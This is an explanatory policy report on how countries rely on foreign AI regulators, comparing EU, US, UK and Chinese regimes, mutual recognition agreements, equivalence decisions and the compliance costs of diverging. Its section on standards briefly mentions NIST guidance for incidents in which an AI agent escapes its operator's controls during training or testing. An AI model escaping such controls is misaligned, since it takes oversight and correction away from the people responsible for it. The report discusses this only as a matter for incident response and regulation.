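# Regulatory dependence and mutual recognition in national standards for frontier AI

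## What does it mean for a country to depend on another country's AI regulator?

Regulatory dependence means relying on rules, tests or permissions that another government controls. A mid-sized country that wants the most capable AI models to be safe for its people has little direct control over them. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and a legal commentary on Mondaq in September 2026 judged the European Union's AI Act to be the most comprehensive law on AI. The United Kingdom, Canada and Switzerland are outside all three jurisdictions. A government in that position can copy the EU's rules, accept foreign regulators' approvals, negotiate a treaty under which each side accepts the other's checks, or write its own rules and hope that foreign developers follow them. Each option involves some regulatory dependence.

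Countries accept a good deal of dependence on foreign regulators in other fields, including aviation. Dependence is harder in AI partly because "approval", "standard" and "licence" mean quite different things in Brussels, Washington, London and Beijing, and a government that offers to recognise a foreign approval needs to know what the foreign regulator actually did.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, calls the term a moving benchmark, since a model qualifies only by matching or beating the best models of the day. A model can therefore drop out of the category without becoming any safer. The report gives OpenAI,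 Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also in the field.

A standard is a written specification of what a product should do or how its maker should behave, and it may not be binding. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

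Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a rule. The AI Act requires it for systems the EU calls high-risk, such as AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. Either the maker or a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state, does the assessment. The requirement does not cover general-purpose models, which fall under a separate part of the Act, as the National Law Review explains in a guide for company lawyers.

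An approval is a regulator's decision to let a company sell a particular product, as when a medicines agency clears a new vaccine. A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. The most important licences for AI are export licences. In 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia requiring licences for certain products bound for China (HSF Kramer, 2026).

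Divergence is a difference between two countries' rules or procedures for the same product. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and puts heavier duties on its developer, once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). A very large model with modest hacking ability could therefore fall under the European rule but not the American one. A third country could copy the European threshold into its own law, but not the American benchmark, because it is classified.

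### Market dependence and supply dependence

Market dependence arises because a country's firms need to sell in the larger regulator's market. The AI Act applies wherever a company places AI on the EU market, and also where people in the EU use an AI system's output, so a Canadian firm that sells recruitment software in Germany must meet European rules that Canada's parliament never voted on. The extent of a country's dependence varies with how much its firms sell there. A company that serves only domestic customers can ignore the Act, and an exporter can leave the European market if compliance costs more than the sales are worth.

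Supply dependence arises when a country's users and testers need products whose release another government controls, which gives that government power over them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer reports. Anthropic could not restrict the service to US citizens, so it disabled the models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued the US government over the harm to its business. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban" and noted that some of the Anthropic employees who built the models are foreign nationals.

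No Canadian statute would have restored access for Legion's Canadian teams. A firm could have complied with every Canadian and EU rule that month and still lost the product. Market dependence and supply dependence call for different remedies. A recognition treaty can ease market dependence by sparing exporters a second round of checks, but it does little for supply dependence. If the EU agreed to accept Swiss test certificates, the US would still have no obligation to let Swiss testers see a model.

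China is also a supplier state, and it has begun to assert control over its AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that concern models and AI agents. The controls would also cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology. *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says Chinese state media reported a week later that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new policy and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain exportable and that it will simplify the procedure for open-source releases. Open release weakens the supplier's control, because users who have already downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, keep them even if Beijing later changes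 its policy. The controls therefore mainly affect future models.

Even a jurisdiction with market power can depend on foreign suppliers for access to frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 when the newer Mythos 5.1 was already out, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason for keeping the newer model from Britain's testers, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the decision was purely its own. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress says it is an open question whether the US government's testing framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

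### Three regimes

EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose model on its market to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can request information, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says its first choice is technical talks with developers, with penalties for cases where talks fall short.

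The United States has voluntary review before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials finished the framework for this in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The main civilian testing centre, which is part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until a presidential order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Six large companies have also signed an accord with the administration in which they promise to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the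 end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In the United Kingdom, developers voluntarily submit models for testing to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a specialist public body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. They often do this before release, and they can decline. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 at about the same time, making it the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before launch. British law gave AISI no power to require access.

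### What "approval" usually means

None of these regimes requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model, and few countries do. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it does not have to wait for approval. The American order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would instead require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the bill, a developer could still deploy its model if the government missed its deadline.

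When one government talks of accepting another's approval of a frontier model, that approval is usually a test result, a document on file or an informal clearance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of informal clearance. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released the model to only a small group of partners, saying the US government had requested the limit. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A foreign regulator could learn from this that American officials had lifted their objection, but not what they had tested or what threshold they had used.

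Some observers think the American system already amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the June export controls made a voluntary scheme compulsory, because every other developer saw what had happened to Anthropic ten days after the order. Lennett reports that Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, dismissed its voluntarism as a "continuing fiction". Those who reject the licensing label have a point in law, since a US developer that skips the review breaks no rule. The distinction matters less to foreign users, because the Commerce Department can make their access to a model depend on its permission, as it did in June.

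### China's filing system

China comes closest to an exception. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the national internet regulator, and another 955 applications built on models already on file had registered with its local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator added 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October.

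China's filing requirement for generative AI rests on Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, in the English text of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The draft would have required the assessment from every provider of generative AI to the public, as the Library of Congress (2023) noted. In practice, the provider tests its own service against a national document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, and submits the report. By early 2026, filing in Beijing took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*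 (2026). The regulator may take down a public service that has not filed, and app stores must check compliance before they list a service, according to the China chapter of Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no such gate before release. It applies to services offered to the mainland Chinese public, not to models as such. The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a developer could train a frontier model, use it internally and offer it only to foreigners without meeting Article 17. The concerns behind the system also differ from those of a Western testing institute. The first duty in the Measures is to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the safety requirements centre on 29 types of risk in illegal or unhealthy content. If a foreign service breaks the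 rules, Article 20 lets the regulator call for "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it.

A Chinese filing number would give a foreign government little assurance that an AI service is safe. During 2026, Chinese police inspected firms whose models and services had already filed or registered, and found problems with training data at more than 60% of them, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). More than 200 services had not carried out the required cybersecurity protection scheme. Many firms wrongly assumed that their own product needed nothing further if the underlying model was on file. The police bureau corrected them and added that filing is a procedure for admission to the market and does not prove that a service is safe, as Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, reported in *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*.

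## What forms can alignment and recognition take?

Once a government understands what a foreign approval amounts to, it must decide how far to rely on it. The options range from writing its own rules and exchanging information with other regulators to dynamic alignment, a commitment to follow another regulator's rules as they change. Several arrangements lie between the two. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is a treaty under which each side accepts specified tests, certificates or approvals from the other. An equivalence decision is one side's revocable finding that another country's rules achieve the same result as its own. Unilateral recognition means accepting foreign approvals or tests without getting the same in return.

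The table lists the options, starting with those that leave the smaller country most control.

| Option | Who writes the rule | Who tests | Who can reopen a decision | Who can end it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rules with information-sharing | Each country | Each country | Each country, for its own market | Either side, at once |
| Shared technical standards | International committees; each government decides whether to adopt the result | Each country | Each country | Either side, as fast as it can change its own rules |
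| MRA covering tests only | The importing country | Designated bodies in the exporting country | The importing country, usually through a joint committee | Either side, after the treaty's notice period, often six months |
| MRA covering the rules | The exporting country | The exporting country | Both sides, through a joint committee | Either side, after the treaty's notice period |
| Equivalence decision | The exporting country | The exporting country's supervisor | The recognising side alone | The recognising side alone, by repeal or by letting it expire |
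| Unilateral recognition | The foreign regulator | The foreign regulator | The foreign regulator; the recognising country can refuse a product at home | The recognising country, as fast as it can change its own rules |
| Copying the rules once | The larger regulator at first, then the copying country | The copying country | The copying country's regulators and courts | The copying country, by ordinary legislation |
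| Dynamic alignment | The larger regulator, continuously | Bodies on either side, against the larger regulator's rules | Both sides, but the larger regulator's court may settle what the rules mean | Either side, after notice, usually at the cost of market access |

The order is approximate. A parliament can amend a copied law the following year. An equivalence decision leaves the smaller country's law unchanged but can end for reasons unrelated to that law.

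### Own rules and shared standards

The UK government's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a chapter of Britain's trade agreement with India, aims to remove unnecessary obstacles, make rules more transparent, exchange information and cooperate. If two AI regulators agreed only to this, AISI could share its findings about a model with a foreign counterpart, but each government would still make its own decision. Firms that sell in both markets would pay for two sets of checks, a problem British manufacturers have faced with the UK product mark.

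Shared technical standards remove some of that duplication, since two governments can refer to the same specification in their separate laws. Such standards are usually voluntary, but trade law gives some of them weight. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes a dispute over an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, caught mostly by European boats. Peru sold a Pacific species under the same name. In 2002 the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeal body held that the EU had to allow the Peruvian label, relying in part on a voluntary international food standard. A government that departs from such a standard must do more to justify its rule, even if the rule treats domestic and foreign products alike. An international standard for testing AI could one day put similar pressure on a country that preferred its own test.

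### Recognising each other's tests

In a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) on conformity assessment, the importing country sets the rules and a body in the exporting country checks that products meet them. The EU and the United States negotiated one in 1997 for six sectors, including telecommunications equipment, medical devices and recreational boats. Under an agreement of this type, a body in the United States can check an American firm's telephone equipment against the rules that apply in Germany before the firm sells it there.

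1. The two sides agree on a framework text and an annex for each sector, which identifies the relevant laws and the responsible authorities.
2. The US government designates laboratories on American soil that it judges competent to test against European rules. European governments designate laboratories to test against American rules.
3. Each side reviews the other's list and can challenge a laboratory on it.
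4. The firm sends its equipment to a designated American laboratory, which tests it against the European rules and issues a certificate.
5. German authorities accept the certificate without repeating the test. They can still act against a product that turns out to be dangerous.
6. A joint committee of officials from both sides handles disputes, such as whether a laboratory is still competent.

The rules on the two sides remain different. The certificate shows that the equipment meets European requirements, but not that it meets American ones. A firm that sells in both markets may therefore need two tests, and perhaps two production lines, although one laboratory can now do all the testing. The laboratory has to train its staff in both sets of rules and passes the cost on. Nicolaidis and Shaffer suspect that the promised saving "may have been only a mirage".

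This kind of agreement also requires rules that a foreign laboratory can read. A Canadian laboratory could learn to test a medical AI system against the published requirements of the EU's AI Act, and Article 39 of the Act allows for foreign bodies to do this testing. The same laboratory could not test a model against the NSA's benchmark, because that benchmark is classified.

Much of the work on the 1997 agreement went into making the American side trustworthy. The United States had no coordinated system for accrediting testing laboratories, and European officials doubted that US regulators could vouch for them. NIST, which now houses the federal testing centre for AI, responded with a programme to oversee the country's conformity assessment bodies. The Federal Communications Commission, which had certified all new telecommunications equipment itself, began letting private laboratories do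 so in 1998. The EU also insisted that governments make the final commitments even where private bodies did the testing. On that reasoning, the outside auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire would not satisfy a foreign government unless a US authority vouched for their reports.

The electrical safety annex stalled. American manufacturers could already get their products certified without much difficulty, so none of them pressed the US workplace safety regulator to recognise European laboratories. In 2004 the European Commission concluded from its experience that agreements covering only tests had proved unattainable. It preferred agreements based on common standards, or on standards that both sides accept as equivalent. Nicolaidis and Shaffer warn that experience could change this conclusion, and governments have continued to sign mutual recognition agreements, including one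 that Britain and Switzerland concluded in November 2022 (UK government, *UK/Switzerland*, 2026).

### Who checks the laboratories

A government that designates a laboratory needs evidence that the laboratory is competent. Much of this evidence comes from accreditation bodies, usually one per country, which assess laboratories and certifiers against international guides. The accreditation bodies also assess one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own.

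Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum ran these arrangements worldwide. They decided in 2019 to merge, and in October 2024 they legally established the new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. It admitted 156 accreditation bodies as founding members, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had begun full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own multilateral recognition arrangement. Its remit extends to inspection bodies, biobanks and organisers of proficiency tests, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

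UKAS, the British accreditation body, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Governments have not promised that much. The parties to the arrangement are accreditation bodies, so a regulator that has signed no treaty can still insist on its own test. Accreditation also concerns whether a laboratory applies a method properly, not whether the method measures the right thing. The EU and the United States do not yet agree on whether computing power or hacking ability should identify the models that need most scrutiny, and accrediting more laboratories would not settle that.

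### Recognising each other's rules: Cassis de Dijon

An agreement can cover the rules as well as the tests. Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, describes an arrangement in which each regulator accepts the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for its own. A firm can then sell abroad without meeting all of the foreign country's requirements.

The best-known case began in September 1976, when the German cooperative Rewe asked to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The federal spirits monopoly replied that Rewe could import the drink but not sell it. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, and cassis has 15 to 20%.

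Germany pointed out that its minimum-alcohol rule applied equally to German and French liqueurs. It also argued that weak drinks build alcohol tolerance more easily than strong ones and have an unfair price advantage because alcohol is the most heavily taxed ingredient. The European Court of Justice rejected these arguments in *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979). It observed that Germans could already buy many weak drinks and usually diluted strong ones, and it found that a label showing origin and strength would protect buyers well enough. A drink "lawfully produced and marketed" in one member state could therefore be sold in any other.

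Where there are no common European rules, the Court still lets a country enforce its own if it needs them for public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax supervision.

Germany had also warned that the least demanding country's rule would become the rule for everyone, and that one state could legislate for the whole Community without the others' knowledge. The Court did not dispute the prediction, but decided that a minimum strength for liqueurs was too minor an interest to outweigh free trade. That was reasonable for a liqueur, whose main risks fall on a buyer who can read the label. It is a poor guide to a frontier model that helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, because the hospital never chose the product. A safety rule for such models would be a strong candidate for the Court's exception. The judgment also rests on a treaty that binds EU members and a court that enforces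 it, and neither Britain nor Canada has such an arrangement with the EU.

Elsewhere, governments have to negotiate recognition, and they attach conditions to it. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this "managed" mutual recognition and argue that recognition is always managed to some degree. Before accepting foreign rules, officials decide which differences they can tolerate. Afterwards, they monitor the other side through regular contact between regulators and provide some redress for consumers who are harmed. The exporting country's regulator is supposed to consider people abroad as well as at home. These conditions are meant to prevent the race to the bottom that Germany warned of in the cassis case by making the importing country's consent depend on the exporting country keeping up its standards.

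### What world trade law requires

WTO members have much weaker duties to recognise each other's rules than EU members do. Under Article 2.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a member must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's regulations as equivalent, even if they differ from its own. The duty applies only if the importing country is satisfied that the foreign rules adequately fulfil the objectives of its own, and a government can still refuse a request after considering it properly.

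Article 6, on testing, is somewhat firmer. Members must accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to their own. They can first ask for consultations on whether the foreign laboratories are competent and will remain so, and must consider accreditation as evidence. They can also limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting government has designated. The article encourages members to negotiate MRAs when others ask, but does not require them to conclude one. The EU and Canada wrote Articles 2 to 6 into their own trade agreement and added separate protocols on accepting each other's test results, according to the treaty text on Lewik.

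A committee of WTO members drew up a list of ways to accept foreign test results, which the WTO (2014) includes in its handbook on the agreement. They range from MRAs and accreditation to unilateral recognition and the supplier's own declaration that its product complies. A country that recognises one partner's tests must still follow the WTO's rules against discrimination, and a member with equally good laboratories could bring a complaint.

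It is uncertain how trade law applies to AI, for two reasons. First, the agreement on technical barriers covers goods, and a model that users reach over the internet looks more like a service. The corresponding provision for services, as Nicolaidis and Shaffer quote it, concerns the recognition of education, experience, licences and certificates. Second, many AI rules govern how developers work, not only what they sell, and importing countries used to have little say over production methods abroad. In the early 1990s two trade panels found that the United States could not ban tuna imports because of a fishing technique that killed dolphins, though the United States blocked adoption of their reports. By 2001 the WTO's appeal body allowed the United States, subject to conditions, to ban shrimp from boats without devices that let turtles escape. A rule on how companies train or guard their models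 has more in common with the shrimp rule than with a rule on the product itself, such as a minimum strength for liqueur.

### The Swiss stock exchanges

The EU's treatment of the Swiss stock exchanges shows how one side can use recognition as leverage when it alone makes the decision. Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to trade most shares either within the EU or on a foreign exchange that the Commission has found equivalent. Many Swiss companies' shares traded in both the EU and Switzerland, but their largest market was in Switzerland.

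In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017), the European Commission granted the Swiss exchanges equivalence for one year. It found that Swiss law met all four requirements: authorisation and supervision of exchanges, clear rules on admitting shares to trading, regular disclosure by companies, and action against insider dealing and manipulation. But it tied any extension to progress on a separate treaty that would set common institutions for Switzerland's participation in the single market. A year later, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018), the Commission again found Swiss law equivalent but extended recognition only to 30 June 2019.

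The Swiss government had meanwhile put the draft treaty out for consultation. In June 2019 it asked for clarification on state subsidies, wage protection and free movement, according to *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019) by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, offered clarification but no renegotiation. On 17 June Johannes Hahn, the commissioner in charge of the talks, wrote to Juncker in a letter seen by Bloomberg that letting recognition expire "may be just the warning shot across the bow they need". Hahn also did not want to appear lenient because of the Brexit negotiations. The Commission told member states' ambassadors why it was using a technical decision for political pressure, according to Agence Europe's *Link between institutional agreement and equivalence for Swiss stock exchange generally supported*.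 Recognition lapsed at the end of the month, although the Commission had never found fault with the Swiss rules.

Switzerland responded with a measure it had prepared in advance, banning EU trading venues from dealing in Swiss companies' shares from 1 July. The EU's trading obligation did not apply to shares no longer regularly traded in the EU, so European firms could go on buying Swiss shares in Zurich. About three weeks later, Bruegel found trading volumes within their normal range and judged the Swiss exchange neither worse nor better off, though this was early evidence. However, according to a legal review on Mondaq, Swiss-listed shares no longer counted as sufficient payment in a cross-border takeover under EU law unless the bidder also offered cash.

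Despite the pressure, Switzerland abandoned the treaty in 2021, saying that it had no chance in a popular vote. The ban on EU trading stayed in place until 1 May 2025, when the Swiss government lifted it because the EU had changed the underlying law. Switzerland was still seeking recognition at the time, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025). Since January 2026, Britain and Switzerland have recognised each other's rules for trading venues under a separate agreement.

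Switzerland could withstand losing the EU's recognition of its stock exchanges because European investors wanted shares that traded mainly in Zurich. A country that depends on the EU's recognition of its AI tests, or on American permission to use a model, will seldom have anything comparable to withhold.

### Unilateral recognition, copying and dynamic alignment

A country can avoid that pressure by recognising foreign approvals without asking for anything in return. Medicines regulators call a form of this "reliance". This recognition needs no treaty, and the recognising government can end it at any time. But the foreign regulator has no duty to share its files, consider people in the recognising country or give notice before changing its checks.

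Countries also recognise foreign rules without deciding to. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that the United States needed no agreement to import Mexican goods made under weaker labour laws or Korean chips made under weaker environmental ones. Similarly, when people in a country with no law on frontier models use an American or Chinese model, the country accepts whatever oversight the developer had at home, even if there was none.

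A government that copies a foreign law can enforce it itself, but its exporters do not gain access to the larger market, because the regulator there has no obligation to accept their certificates. Common rules do make a later mutual recognition agreement easier to negotiate, since officials on both sides know what the tests are for. The copy goes out of date when the original changes. If the EU raised its threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the most closely supervised models, a country that had copied the old figure would still apply its strictest rules to models the EU had exempted from them.

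Under dynamic alignment, a country solves that problem by giving up its freedom to set different rules. In March 2026 Switzerland signed a package of agreements that commits it to adopt new EU law in the areas covered, including free movement, transport and conformity assessment. The package includes the existing MRA, whose updated annex covers twenty product sectors, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). Unresolved disputes may go to a joint arbitration tribunal. If the outcome depends on the meaning of EU law, the tribunal must ask the EU's Court of Justice for an interpretation and then decide the case itself, according to Libnanews' *UE-Suíça*.

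The Swiss People's Party says the package would strip Swiss voters of their power as supreme lawmaker, and opponents call it an "EU submission treaty". The government replies that it has won more leeway in adopting new EU rules than the 2021 draft offered, according to dpa-AFX's *EU und Schweiz schließen Abkommen für engere Kooperation* (2026). The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13. The Swiss parliament has not finished work on it, and its committees disagree on whether a referendum should require a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters.

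If Swiss voters reject the package, the existing agreements will remain valid but the EU will stop updating them. Swiss makers of medical devices already lost easy access to the EU market this way in 2021, when the EU brought in new rules and did not update the agreement to match.

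## What does it cost to differ, and what does it cost to align?

A government that writes its own AI rules makes firms pay for a second set of checks, and some firms may decide that its market is not worth the expense. A government that follows a larger regulator avoids most of that cost, but its people live under rules that others wrote and can change. A simple formula puts both on the same scale:

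Value of an option = P + F − D − R − (q × A)

Every term is an amount of money per year except q, which is a probability.

- P is the protection gained, meaning the harm that the option prevents at home compared with having no rule.
- F is the fit with local needs, such as the country's language, courts and health service. It is negative if the rule suits the country badly.
- D is duplicated compliance, the money firms spend on checks that repeat ones they have already passed elsewhere. Firms pay it first and recover some of it through higher prices.
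- R is the cost of running a regulator. Recognition lowers R but does not remove it, because officials still have to read foreign files and deal with products that go wrong.
- q is the chance that the country loses access or gets it late.
- A is the value of the access at stake, both to people at home who use foreign products and to the country's own exporters. For a delay, A is the value of the months lost.

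Officials can estimate D and R fairly well from surveys and budgets. P is much harder to estimate for frontier models, since it depends on the likelihood and size of accidents that have not yet happened. The formula is therefore most useful for working out how much protection an option would need to provide. If writing its own rules would cost a country £100m a year more than recognition, counting D, R and q × A, officials need grounds for thinking that the country's own checks would prevent at least £100m more harm a year, or that their better fit with the country's needs would be worth that much.

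A high D can also raise q by pushing a firm out of the market. A country cannot fully control q, because a supplier's government can order access cut off regardless of local rules.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells an AI service in two countries and earns a 30% margin in both. Each country runs a separate procedure that costs the company £10m a year. These figures are invented.

| | Larger country (sales of £2bn) | Smaller country (sales of £20m) |
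|---|---|---|
| Profit before any procedure | £600m | £6m |
| Profit after a separate procedure costing £10m | £590m | −£4m |
| Profit if recognition cuts the cost to £1m | £599m | £5m |

The company stays in the larger country, where the £10m annual procedure takes less than 2% of its profit, and leaves the smaller one, where it would lose £4m a year. If recognition cuts the cost to £1m, it stays in both. At a 30% margin, a company needs annual sales of about £33m in a country to cover a £10m procedure, but only about £3.3m to cover a £1m one.

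The same procedure costs the larger country £10m in duplicated compliance but leaves the smaller country without the service. People in the smaller country avoid the service's risks only because they can't use it. The result also depends on the company paying every year, as it would if each new version needed a fresh check. If it paid £10m once, it would earn the money back in 20 months and would probably stay.

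### Why frontier developers are different

In the example, the firm's sales in a country are small compared with the cost of entry. Frontier developers are seldom in that position. Anthropic's revenue was about $17bn in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A national procedure costing $15m would equal about two hours of that revenue. At a 30% margin, Anthropic would have reason to leave a country only if that country supplied less than 0.1% of its revenue. Anthropic's overall margin was negative, with an operating loss of $567m for the quarter (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*). But training a model costs the same whether or not it is sold in one more country, so the margin on sales in an extra country is higher than the overall margin.

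Estimates of what the EU's model rules cost a developer are also small. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, puts the cost at roughly €0.8m for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4m for one trained with 10²⁶, or 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in each model. The estimate for the smaller model includes €362,500 for five extra staff on San Francisco salaries to test it for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The analysis assumes that larger models need longer testing.

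These figures need some caution because the analysts priced a draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, not the final Act, and no technical standards existed at the time. They counted chip purchases as investment in the model, which makes compliance look like a smaller share of the total. They also used the result to argue for stricter rules. Even so, if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about €14m for a model that cost €2bn to build. A developer's research budget is also much larger than the cost of its final training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5bn on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500m went on the final training runs of the models it released.

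An American estimate also suggests a small burden. The US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours per company. Industry groups called this far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even the highest is less than one employee's working year.

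The EU's strictest model rules apply to only 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Smaller companies that build high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, are closer to the invented example. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites an estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office that puts the cost of one such system at about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects other estimates, which run to €400,000 for some systems or add as much as 17% to development costs.

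### Delay, fines and uncertainty

Waiting for approval can cost a frontier developer far more than the procedure. A country that supplied 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have brought in about $57m a month. If a national check delayed a new model there by three months and customers bought nothing while they waited, Anthropic would lose about $170m in sales, more than ten times the $15m cost of the procedure. In practice the loss would be smaller, because many customers would keep using the older model. But Anthropic was selling Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 by September, so a six-month check of Mythos 5 would have ended after the model had been replaced.

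AI agents may soon run many of the required tests and draft the reports, which would lower D. However, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* points out that automation cannot reduce the cost of a fixed waiting period, such as a mandatory six-month delay before developers can release a model's weights.

Fines can also drive a developer away, because they can grow with its worldwide sales while the benefit of staying depends on sales in one country. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1bn on Anthropic's revenue of $33bn for the first nine months of 2026. A country that supplied 1% of that revenue would have brought in about $330m, so if it copied the EU's penalty, its maximum fine would be three times the company's sales there. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a small country that copies this formula gives developers a stronger reason to leave than any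 testing fee would.

Even the EU has lost access to a model, for reasons the invented example would not predict. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. The European market is too large for a fixed cost of a few million euros to explain that decision. Smaller developers do leave over costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of the apps on Google's app store to exit.

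### Swiss medical devices after May 2021

Swiss medical device makers lost easy access to the EU market in 2021, which shows what happens to an industry when recognition ends. The EU's new medical device regulation took effect on 26 May, and Switzerland and the EU were due to update their mutual recognition agreement (MRA) the same day. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, the European Commission refused because talks on the wider treaty between Switzerland and the EU had stalled. From then on, the EU treated Swiss devices like those of any other outside country.

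A Swiss manufacturer now had to relabel its products and appoint a representative in the EU, whose duties included product liability. The trade association Swiss Medtech estimated that this would cost the industry CHF 114m at first and CHF 75m a year afterwards, or about 2% and 1.4% of its annual exports to the EU.

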